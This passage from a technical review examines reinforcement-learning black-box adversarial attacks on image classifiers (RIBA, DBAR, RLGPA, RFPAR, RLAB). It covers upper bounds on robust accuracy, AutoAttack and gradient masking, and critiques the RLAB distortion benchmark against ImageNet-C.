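| Textured squares | random sampling | 1.10% | 5.42% | 3,522.5 |
| Textured squares | agent | 0.30% | 5.06% | 1,137 |

With colored rectangles, the agent covered less than a third of the area that random sampling did, perhaps partly because its reward penalizes area. With textured squares, both methods covered about the same area, but the agent used 68% fewer queries. For targeted attacks with up to ten such patches, the agent used 8,643 queries and random sampling used 14,345. Both methods succeeded on more than 99% of the images.

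The agent may have needed fewer queries more because of its stopping rule than because of learning. The sampling method's average of 3,522.5 queries is exactly what it would be if the method used 2,500 queries per patch and placed 1,409 patches on the 1,000 images. Its targeted average is equally consistent with 5,000 queries per patch. Both per-patch figures equal the corresponding query limit divided by the maximum number of patches. If sampling worked this way, it used its full allowance on every patch, while the agent stopped as soon as its reward leveled off. Random sampling with a similar stopping rule would be a fairer control.

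The attack also defeated a model trained to resist small pixel changes. Colored rectangles covering an average of 0.48% of the image reduced the model's accuracy from 61.6% to zero, so training against one kind of change may give little protection against another.

### Learning from labels or in a compressed space

Among the label-only attacks, DBAR, by Huang and colleagues, is the most similar to RIBA. In DBAR's single-image version, the only state is the original image, the action is a complete perturbation, and the reward depends on the label and the size of the perturbation. This is a bandit problem too, although DBAR passes the image through two full neural networks at every step. Since the image is always the same, the actor network only has to produce one mean and one spread for each pixel value. RIBA stores these in a table instead.

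The critics differ more. DBAR's critic takes the image as input and estimates the average reward, a single number that the agent uses to judge whether a perturbation did better or worse than usual. RIBA's critic takes the perturbation as input, so the agent can also use it to work out how to change the perturbation to increase the reward.

DBAR, HopSkipJump and an older label-only method, Boundary Attack, all had a 100% success rate against ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, so the results against VGG-11 are more informative. With up to 20,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.04, DBAR fooled VGG-11 on 84% of the CIFAR-10 images, HopSkipJump on 78% and Boundary Attack on 71%. On STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, HopSkipJump did better, with 90% against DBAR's 78%. Huang and colleagues suspect that DBAR's first perturbations were too small to flip the label.

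DBAR's perturbations also transferred better. Those made against VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 fooled ResNet-20 in 36% of cases, compared with 10% for both rivals. In the other direction, the rates were 13% and 4%. However, larger perturbations tend to transfer better, and Huang and colleagues don't report the sizes for this test.

*Black-box attacks on image classification model with advantage actor-critic algorithm* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2023) keeps the step-by-step structure that RIBA drops. The attack compresses an ImageNet image into a short code. The agent, which consists of an actor and a critic, then adds a small perturbation to the code at each step, so the state changes as the attack proceeds. Krone and colleagues group this attack with DBAR rather than with attacks that need a separate training phase.

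Kang and colleagues report that the attack fooled the classifier on most images within a limited number of steps. As with QTRL, the success rate is hard to interpret without a control that uses unedited reconstructions.

### What a fresh start throws away

Deleting the agent after each image also deletes anything it learned that would help on the next one. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *RLGPA*, a label-only attack with a different goal, which is to change as few pixel values as possible. RLGPA starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels and restores groups of pixel values to the original as long as the label stays wrong. A deep Q-network chooses among seven ways of forming and ordering the groups, based on how the search is going.

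Zhou and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with 2,000 queries each. When they kept the network's experience from one image to the next, the finished attacks changed a median of 24.5 of an image's 3,072 values. When they reset the network for every image, the median was 122.5, the same as for a network that never trained.

The result is weaker evidence against fresh starts than it seems, because on most images the reset network never trained. It begins to train only after 128 decisions, and each decision can take up to 32 queries, so 2,000 queries may allow as few as 63 decisions. RIBA, by contrast, makes 160 updates after every failed query.

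An untrained network is also a poor baseline because it may favor a bad option by chance. The next table shows how often each version ended with at most 1% of the values changed.

| How RLGPA chooses its next move | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Network that keeps its experience | 59% |
| The same option every time, chosen for its good results | 57% |
| At random | 46% |
| Network reset for each image | 21% |

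Experience clearly helped the network, but the best fixed option did almost as well, and the difference between their results was not statistically significant.

*RFPAR*, the attack from *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks*, resets its agent even while it is attacking an image. The agent chooses the positions and colors of a few pixels, and its reward is the drop in the correct class's probability, plus 1 if the attack succeeds. When the reward stops improving, the program keeps the best altered image, deletes what the agent has learned, and starts again from that image. Against ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet, RFPAR fooled the classifier on 95.3% of the images with an average of 442 queries. Pixle, an earlier attack that rearranges pixels at random, fooled it on 89.1% of the images with an average of 663 queries.

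RLGPA's network learns how to search, and a good search method may work on many images. RFPAR's agent instead learns which pixels to change, and that learning can become a handicap once the agent has changed the most useful ones. RIBA's table of pixel changes is even more specific to one image, so there is little reason to keep it for other images.

Li and colleagues trained a separate network on earlier successful attacks to predict a good mean from which to start the search on each new image. From a good starting point, NATTACK often succeeded in fewer than 100 rounds, although at the default of 300 queries per round that could still mean almost 30,000 queries.

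## What an attack's success rate says about robustness

An attack's success rate depends partly on the attack, so someone testing a classifier needs a number that describes the classifier alone. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change the perturbation budget allows. There are too many possible changes to check them all. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so one image has up to 17³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

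Testers therefore rely on attacks, but a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. A successful attack produces an altered image, and one query can confirm that the classifier mislabels it. A failed attack may mean that no such image exists, or only that the attack didn't find it. As Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a high measured robust accuracy can result from a strong defense or a weak attack.

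### An upper bound on robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then breaks 380 of those 950, a success rate of 40%. The 50 images that the classifier already got wrong fail too, because making no change at all is within the budget. At least 430 images therefore fail under some allowed change, and at most 570 can survive all of them. In general,

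robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

An attack's success rate gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. The bound is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, and the success rate is measured only on those images. Robust accuracy equals the bound only if the attack finds an adversarial example wherever one exists. Running several attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds can lower the bound but never raise it.

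The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that Krone and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 94.98%. RIBA and Square Attack both succeeded on every image, so its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 is zero. SimBA failed on a few images, but its results alone would still give an upper bound of 0.18%. Once an older attack has reduced a network's robust accuracy to zero at a given budget, a faster attack can't lower it further.

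The bound is much looser when attacks often fail. In Domico and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded against ViT-B/16 31% of the time, slightly more often than their maximum-loss agent. That result shows only that robust accuracy is at most about 69%. The network had no special protection, so a white-box attack with the same budget would probably succeed on most of the remaining images.

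### Success, distance and queries

Papers on attack agents use three numbers as evidence about robustness: how often the attack succeeds within a budget, how small a change it finds, and how many queries it needs. These numbers can support opposite conclusions. On CIFAR-10, Domico and colleagues' minimum-norm agent succeeded far less often against ViT-B/16 than against ResNet-50, which suggests that ViT-B/16 is much more robust. But the agent's average change was only about a third as large on ViT-B/16, and it needed slightly fewer queries, which suggests the opposite. The likely explanation is that the averages exclude failed attacks, and the agent succeeded against ViT-B/16 only on the easiest images.

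An attack's success rate within a budget bounds the classifier's robustness only at that budget. Scionis and colleagues recommend plotting the share of images still classified correctly as the budget grows from zero. Attacks that look for the smallest change that switches the predicted label can supply the whole curve, because the size of each change they find is an upper bound on that image's distance from the decision boundary.

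RLAB's results are less informative than this because Sarkar and colleagues publish only summary figures. On ResNet-50, the average L2 distance was 2.48 and the maximum 4.74, so a budget of 4.74 is enough to fool the classifier on every attacked image. At a budget of 3, a common choice for ImageNet, the average implies only that the attack succeeds on at least 17% of the images. (If more than 83% of the distances were above 3, the average would exceed 2.48.) The true share is probably much higher and could be calculated from the distances for individual images.

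The number of queries measures how much work an attack takes. The ResNet-18 in Krone and colleagues' tests had the same decision boundary throughout, yet SimBA needed more than twice as many queries as RIBA, and removing the logarithm from RIBA's reward raised its average number of queries to more than five times as many.

Query counts give some information about an image's distance from the decision boundary when the attack and the classifier stay the same. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query-based attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that some images were hard for all of them. They plotted a ResNet-50's predictions on flat slices through the space of possible images, and the hard images lay farther from the boundary than the easy ones. But a slice shows only two of the 150,528 dimensions, and the nearest part of the boundary may lie outside it.

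Comparing query counts between classifiers is riskier. Zheng and colleagues divided the average number of queries by the success rate, and by this measure most attacks were less efficient against ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, than against ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They concluded that the newer networks are more robust to query-based attacks. But in their separate tests of transfer, attacks with access to the weights broke the newer types of network as easily as the ResNets, so the newer networks still had adversarial examples, though these were harder to find through queries.

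Even as a measure of how hard an attack is to carry out, a query count is incomplete. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) designed label-only attacks for cases where some queries are worse for the attacker than others, for example because a service might suspend accounts that upload too many images it considers forbidden. Accounting for these differences improved results by up to 40% in some settings. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), who reviewed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK*, recommend also reporting local running time, which matters for RIBA because it does a lot of computation between queries.

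### RIBA against a robust classifier

Krone and colleagues also attacked a WideResNet-82-8 that had been adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 8/255. The network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). RIBA made it misclassify 18 of 100 CIFAR-10 images that it had classified correctly, with a median of 414 queries and an average of 1,117. PGD, with up to 10,000 steps, also succeeded on 18. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the gradient, succeeded on 13.

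RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists this network with a clean accuracy of 93.11%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, its accuracy falls to 71.59%. AutoAttack therefore breaks 1 − 71.59/93.11, or 23.1%, of the images that the network classifies correctly. The bound puts all four results on the same scale:

| Attack | Correctly classified images broken | Upper bound on robust accuracy |
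|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13% | 81.0% |
| PGD | 18% | 76.4% |
| RIBA | 18% | 76.4% |
| AutoAttack | 23.1% | 71.6% |

With a sample of only 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for RIBA's success rate runs from about 12% to 27%, which puts the bound on robust accuracy between 68% and 82%. RIBA could find as many adversarial examples as AutoAttack on this network, or only half as many. Its five-image lead over FGSM is not statistically significant at the 5% level, even if RIBA succeeded on every image that FGSM did.

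Krone and colleagues conclude that RIBA can match white-box attacks on an adversarially trained model. RIBA and PGD each broke 18 images, which supports this conclusion for PGD, but PGD is a modest standard. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) found that PGD's progress usually levels off after a few steps, so a limit of 10,000 steps probably added little. Krone and colleagues also don't report whether the two attacks broke the same images. If they broke different ones, using both would test robustness better than using either alone.

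They did not run Square Attack on this network, but Croce and Hein's results suggest how well it might have done. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, Square Attack alone broke 66% to 79% of the images that the full AutoAttack broke. The same proportions would give 15 to 18 images out of 100 on the WideResNet-82-8. RIBA's 18 is therefore about what Square Attack might achieve with half as many queries, since Croce and Hein limited it to 5,000 per image and RIBA's limit was twice that.

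### AutoAttack and gradient masking

AutoAttack has four parts, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD with cross-entropy loss** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best image found so far.
- **Targeted APGD** uses a different loss and tries to reach each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.
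- **Targeted FAB** uses the gradient to look for the smallest change that flips the label, again with nine target classes.
- **Square Attack** gets 5,000 queries and no gradient.

The second loss fixes a numerical problem. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier on which this happened for almost every pixel value. Dividing all its raw class scores by a constant changed none of its predictions, but it made PGD much more effective. Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio, does not depend on the scale of the scores:

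DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 2, the loss is −2/8, or −0.25. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers with published robustness claims. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight.

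Many of the original tests had failed because of gradient masking, which makes a model's gradient useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. As *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains, designers can cause it on purpose or by accident by removing gradients, making them too small or adding noise. Black-box attacks don't use gradients, so they can expose the problem. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and should therefore do at least as well. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore treats a black-box attack that succeeds more often than the white-box attack as a sign that the white-box test is flawed.

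The table shows four of Croce and Hein's results. Each figure is the accuracy after the attack, so the strongest attack has the lowest figure.

| Defense | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra images, CIFAR-10 | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 89.98% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
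| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

The first row shows a sound white-box test, in which Square Attack is clearly the weakest of the four attacks. Square Attack is by far the strongest on the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image can switch signals on and off, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how the network behaves nearby. FAB failed on every image, and the original paper had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

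A black-box attack can reveal that a white-box test is faulty without coming close to the correct robustness figure. On the feature-scattering network, Square Attack reduced accuracy by about five points more than the cross-entropy version of APGD, which correctly showed that the APGD test was too weak. But the targeted attacks showed that Square Attack's figure of 59.12% was still more than 22 points too high.

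Square Attack was also the strongest part of AutoAttack on all nine MNIST classifiers. Andriushchenko and colleagues recommend it for cases like these, where gradient-based attacks need many restarts. Such tests can take far more queries than are allowed in comparisons between attack agents. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports a test with 1,000,000 queries per image on an adversarially trained MNIST network, the same number used for Square Attack in an earlier test.

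RIBA and PGD succeeded on the same number of images against the WideResNet-82-8, so Krone and colleagues' test shows no sign of gradient masking. An attack agent would be more useful against a network like the one with k-winners-take-all, where the gradient is a poor guide to finding adversarial images.

Attack agents have a similar weakness, because a classifier can mask its probabilities too. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its raw score leads its rivals' by about 17. A designer could create such leads by multiplying all the scores by 1,000, without changing any label. Domico and colleagues' agent would then reject nearly every step, even on images close to the decision boundary, because the probability would not fall.

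### Rankings that change with the test

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark shows how much the perturbation budget affects a comparison of attacks. At an L-infinity budget of 1/255, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of the images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and the other score-based attacks on 100%. Most of the attacks therefore look equally good at the large budget, even though their success rates differ at smaller budgets.

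The choice of attack can also change which network appears most robust. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T were the hardest to fool for most attacks, but for others, including Bandits, Inception v3 was sometimes as hard or harder. A ranking of classifiers based on a single attack agent could therefore reflect that agent's strengths.

The best attacks in *BlackboxBench* combine queries with gradients from substitute models. None of its 29 attacks is a reinforcement learning agent, so the benchmark offers no direct comparison between such agents and the best attacks.

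Suya and colleagues show that the ranking of two attacks can reverse when both use the same information. An attack called ODS-RGF, which takes its search directions from four substitute models, needed an average of 1,242 queries, while Square Attack needed 2,317 without substitutes. They then combined Square Attack with the same four models. They first tried images that fooled the substitutes, and ran Square Attack only on the images where this failed. The average fell to 117 queries with 100% success, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

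The same objection applies to agents that train before they attack. A fairer baseline for Domico and colleagues' agent would train a substitute model with as many queries as the agent used in training, then start each attack from an image that fools the substitute.

Rankings of defenses also change with the perturbation budget and the norm. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Judged by the whole curve, the classifier that came first under L-infinity came sixteenth under L2.

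AutoAttack's robust accuracy figures are still only upper bounds. Scionis and colleagues built sets of gradient-based attacks with a limit of 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. Under L2, at AutoAttack's usual budgets, these sets lowered the measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points on 13 classifiers that were not used to design them. One ImageNet classifier's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack remained stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

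The benchmark also measures the classifier alone, so its robust accuracy can overstate the danger to a system that screens its inputs first. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so strong that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. Such detectors might not protect a system for long, since an attacker who knows about them can try to fool them as well.

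### Defenses that adapt to a fixed attack

A fixed attack becomes less informative once designers use it to choose defenses. Suppose a team builds twenty versions of a classifier and keeps the one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. This favors versions with fewer adversarial examples, but it also favors versions whose adversarial examples AutoAttack fails to find. The team cannot distinguish these cases from the score alone, so it may select for the second without realizing it.

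A defense's robustness score can drop under a different attack, as happened with MeanSparse on RobustBench. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in a classifier's internal features. Attached to a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, it raised accuracy to 75.28%. Testers then adapted the APGD attack by replacing MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. On another defense, adding images that fooled a related network lowered accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%.

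For this reason, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), who introduced the leaderboard in *RobustBench*, invite outside researchers to submit results from attacks designed for a particular defense. An attack agent whose policy no longer changes is also a fixed attack. A defended classifier can resist the changes that agent usually makes and still be fooled by other small changes. One way to check for this is to train a new agent against the defended classifier.

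### Images that AutoAttack leaves standing

An attack agent is useful for testing robustness if it succeeds on images where existing attacks fail. The direct way to measure this is to run AutoAttack, keep the images that the classifier still labels correctly, and attack those with the agent under the same budget. The WideResNet-82-8 still labels 7,159 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Each success on these images would lower the upper bound on robust accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

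None of the groups that developed these agents appears to have published such a test. RobustBench lists the method behind each result that improves on AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these methods include extra targeted attacks, transferred images and restarts of Square Attack, but no reinforcement learning agent.

The test would also need a control, because any attack may break more images if it gets more queries. On the k-winners-take-all network, 30 restarts of Square Attack and one run of APGD reduced accuracy from the 18.50% measured with AutoAttack to 7.40%, without any learning. The agent should therefore be compared with Square Attack on the surviving images, with both given the same number of extra queries and the agent's training queries counted in its total.

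Krone and colleagues could run a small version of this test with the 100 images they already have. AutoAttack would probably leave about 77 of them correctly classified, and it would take little work to check whether any of RIBA's 18 successes are among those 77.

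## Test sets built by an attack agent

Running an attack agent separately against every classifier takes a lot of computation, and combining attacks takes even more. *RoBIC* (2021) describes two earlier benchmarks that attack each test image in 11 ways, and rejects that approach as too slow for comparing many models. It takes less computation to run the agent once against one classifier, store the distorted images, and test other classifiers on them. Each new classifier then needs only one query per image.

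### Distortion that ignores the classifier

ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, the best-known stored sets of distorted images, were made without attacking or querying a classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced both. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images. Each type has five levels of severity, so the set contains 75 distorted versions of each image. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.

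To score a classifier on one type of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five severity levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The average over all 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, so it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. But most of that improvement comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. When they count only the errors that corruption adds, the ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

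An average over severities can also hide differences between models. *CNS-Bench* (2025) varied the contrast of ImageNet images over seven levels and found that the ranking of the models changed with the level. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C, the highest severity, because the object may be hard to see.

These sets measure average-case robustness, whereas robust accuracy measures the worst case:

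average case = average over corruptions c of the share of images with f(c(x)) = y

worst case = share of images with f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the budget

A classifier's average accuracy under random noise can be much higher than its accuracy against an attacker who chooses the noise. Suppose a classifier is tested with 1,000 random noise patterns on each of 100 photographs. On 80 of the photographs, ten of the patterns cause a wrong label, and on the other 20 none do. The classifier's average accuracy under noise is 99.2%, but an attacker who can choose the pattern for each photograph will fool it on 80% of them.

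Real classifiers show something similar. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) estimates, for every CIFAR-10 test image, how often adding Gaussian noise leads to a mistake. Even models trained on noisy images made many errors around most test images.

### How the RLAB benchmark works

Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, in *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness*, a 2024 conference paper, used RLAB to build rivals to both sets. RLAB distorts the patches to which its victim model is most sensitive, so the images depend on the victim. The procedure goes like this:

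1. Choose a victim model and discard every image that it already mislabels.
2. Let RLAB add Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur to patches of each remaining image until the victim's label changes. The result is severity level 1.
3. Strengthen the distortion to two, three, four and five times that level to make the other four severities.
4. Keep sets whose average L2 distance from the originals is within 25% of the corresponding level of CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C.
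5. Test other models on the same images in three versions: clean, with the standard corruption, and with RLAB's distortion.

The victim models on CIFAR-10 were VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. The ImageNet results use only ResNet-50. For each dataset, Sarkar and colleagues tested the ten RobustBench models that did best on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. Most of these models were specially trained to resist corruption.

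The 2023 preprint of *Benchmark Generation Framework* lists the accuracy of every model. The table averages the ten models for the images made against ResNet-50:

| Dataset and distortion | Clean images | Standard corruption | RLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 97.3% | 87.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 86.7% | 83.9% | 55.7% |
| ImageNet, noise | 91.1% | 59.5% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet, blur | 86.7% | 46.4% | 33.5% |

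RLAB's images are harder in all four cases, by 13 to 28 percentage points. The contrast is especially clear for one network outside the top ten that was trained with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.5% on clean images, 93.4% under ordinary noise and 64.0% under RLAB's noise.

### Less distortion, more errors

On ImageNet, RLAB caused these errors with less distortion than ImageNet-C. At severity 5, its average L2 distance was 41% lower for noise (58.8 versus 99.3) and 68% lower for blur (25.6 versus 79.8). Both gaps are well outside the 25% margin that Sarkar and colleagues describe, but they strengthen the result because a smaller change should normally do less damage.

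The changes are still very large by the standards of adversarial attacks. An L2 distance of 58.8 is nearly 12 times the budget of 5 in the Square Attack tests. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, it would change every value by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sarkar and colleagues quote an average of 2.48 in the paper's introduction, but that figure comes from attacks with 2-by-2 patches, while the ImageNet benchmark uses 8-by-8 patches and strengthened noise.

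Two pictures with matching L2 distances can look unequally distorted. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls such norms inaccurate approximations of perceived distance. Sarkar and colleagues printed examples in which RLAB's pictures look clearer than ImageNet-C's, but they did not ask people to label either set.

The blur comparison also mixes two kinds of blur, because RLAB applies Gaussian blur while the ImageNet-C images have defocus blur. Sarkar and colleagues chose defocus because they found no Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C, but Hendrycks and Dietterich supply it as one of four extra corruptions. Using it would have removed one difference between the two sets.

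Another difference would remain, because ImageNet-C distorts the whole picture while RLAB distorts separate squares. Blurring a square can create a visible border that ordinary blur does not have. A useful control would apply the same distortion to the same number of squares, chosen at random. Comparing results on that set and RLAB's would show how much the choice of squares contributes. Sarkar and colleagues do not report such a test.

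### Which models the images fool

One of the ten ImageNet models is the victim itself. It scores 0% on RLAB's images by construction, since RLAB distorts each image until the victim misclassifies it. Seven others are also ResNet-50s, but with different training, and the remaining two are DeiT models, which are transformers. The preprint also lists results for AlexNet, which was not among the ten.

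| Models tested | ImageNet-C noise | RLAB noise | ImageNet-C blur | RLAB blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, the victim | 36.6% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Seven other ResNet-50s | 54.8% | 30.0% | 44.6% | 31.9% |
| Two DeiT transformers | 87.3% | 78.6% | 56.7% | 55.8% |
| AlexNet | 12.5% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.3% |

RLAB's noise lowers the accuracy of the other ResNet-50s by 25 points more than ImageNet-C's noise does, but it lowers the transformers' accuracy by only 9 points more. With blur, the gap is 13 points for the ResNet-50s and about one point for the transformers. The larger transformer is more accurate on RLAB's blur (59.7%) than on ImageNet-C's (57.4%), and AlexNet is more accurate on both RLAB sets than on their ImageNet-C counterparts. Sarkar and colleagues, however, write that their images reduced accuracy more for every model.

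The images therefore seem to exploit weaknesses that ResNet-50s share. The transformers were also trained differently, so architecture may not be the whole explanation. Either way, a benchmark built by attacking a transformer could produce a different ranking.

Sarkar and colleagues also tested transfer directly on CIFAR-10, averaging over noise and blur:

| Model tested | Images made against ResNet-50 | Images made against Inception v3 | Images made against VGG-16 |
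|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 20.17 | 16.90 |
| Inception v3 | 12.19 | 0 | 16.70 |
| VGG-16 | 8.93 | 12.16 | 0 |

The caption calls these values "classification accuracy mCE", but accuracy is the share of correct labels, while mCE measures error. The values are probably accuracies, because the text describes the zeros as accuracy and a victim must have zero accuracy on images that fool it. If so, transfer is very strong. VGG-16 correctly classifies only 8.93% of the images made against ResNet-50, while random guessing among ten classes would give about 10%.

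The preprint's longer tables suggest a less extreme effect on other networks. An undefended RobustBench network that was not one of the victims kept an average accuracy of 30% to 34% on the same kinds of images, depending on which victim they were made against. The tables also contradict the appendix's statement that noise images made against VGG-16 did not transfer. The ten top models averaged 52.4% accuracy on those images, lower than on the noise images made against Inception v3 (61.8%) or ResNet-50 (65.1%).

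### Audits and failure rates

RLAB's images are close to a worst case for the victim among pictures with noise or blur in a limited number of patches. For any other model, they are harder than randomly distorted images but easier than images from an attack on that model would be. The benchmark score therefore measures neither average-case nor worst-case robustness. A low score proves that the tested model makes mistakes at these distances, but mistakes are expected at an L2 distance of 58.8.

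Sarkar and colleagues present the benchmark mainly as a tool for audits. A company that expects noisy or dim pictures from its cameras can choose those distortions, set their strength and generate a test set from its own images. It can also look for false alarms by generating images that push the classifier toward a particular wrong class. Hewlett Packard Enterprise adds that the victim can be any model or group of models.

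This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses before deployment. If noise in one corner of a picture makes the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the company can investigate why. But the audit can't measure how often the classifier will fail in use, because a camera doesn't place noise where the classifier is most sensitive. For example, RLAB's dead-pixel filter can put dead pixels in a new place for every picture, whereas a real sensor's dead pixels stay in the same place.

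ImageNet-C does not measure failure rates either. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but their benchmark counts all 15 types equally. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) explains that researchers use artificial corruptions because natural ones are expensive to collect.

Photographs taken under controlled conditions come closer to what a camera produces. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a dataset made by photographing ImageNet pictures on a monitor, with the room lights on or off and with different camera settings. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a successor that uses printed pictures and six kinds of lighting. Both datasets include 27 combinations of light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. A company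 could use them to estimate a failure rate if it knew how often its own cameras use each combination.

An audit could also measure robustness between the average and the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes requiring a classifier to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. A company might, for example, count the images that the classifier still labels correctly under at least 99% of randomly drawn distortions. RLAB's stored images cannot replace the random sampling this test requires.

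### Limits of a stored set

Discarding the images that the victim mislabels makes the test set easier. The ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests has an error rate of 23.9% on clean ImageNet images, so a benchmark built against a similar network would leave out about a quarter of them. Many of those images might be difficult for another model too. Using the same images for all three versions makes the comparison between RLAB and ImageNet-C fair, but it doesn't restore the discarded ones. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) argues more generally that a robustness score depends on whether the test images are mostly easy or mostly hard.

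The selection of images may also differ between distortions. In the CIFAR-10 sets made against ResNet-50, the undefended RobustBench network correctly labeled 97.1% of the clean images in the noise comparison but only 80.8% in the blur comparison. The blur images were evidently harder to classify even before RLAB changed them, so the benchmark cannot show whether noise or blur is the greater threat.

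Like any fixed attack, a stored set also cannot adapt to the model under test. The transformers may have scored well because they have few weaknesses, or because their weaknesses differ from the victim's. Running RLAB against them directly would help separate the two explanations, but it would require a new attack on every image. If developers train a classifier on the stored images, a high score would be little evidence of robustness to other distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on their test corruptions for the same reason.

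Hewlett Packard Enterprise has released the RLAB images as a 1.3 GB archive, which is too small to hold distorted versions of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Without compression, it has room for about 8,600 color images of 224 by 224 pixels. That would be about 860 for each of two distortions at each of five severities, even if the archive contained no CIFAR-10 images. With 860 images, an accuracy near 37% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

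No group outside Hewlett Packard Enterprise appears to have published results on these images. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C remain in regular use, for example in *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) and *SwordBench*.

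## Retraining classifiers on the agent's images

Images that fool a classifier can also be used to retrain it. The developer gives each image its correct label and trains the classifier further, so that it learns to ignore the distortion. Sarkar and colleagues suggested retraining on RLAB's images in early 2023. They later published results from attacking retrained classifiers and from testing retrained classifiers on the common corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

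The procedure that Sarkar and colleagues describe in 2025 is short:

1. Run RLAB against a finished classifier, using images from the training set.
2. Train the classifier on the distorted images for five more epochs (passes through the data), at a reduced learning rate so that each update changes the weights only a little.
3. Attack the retrained classifier with images from the test set.

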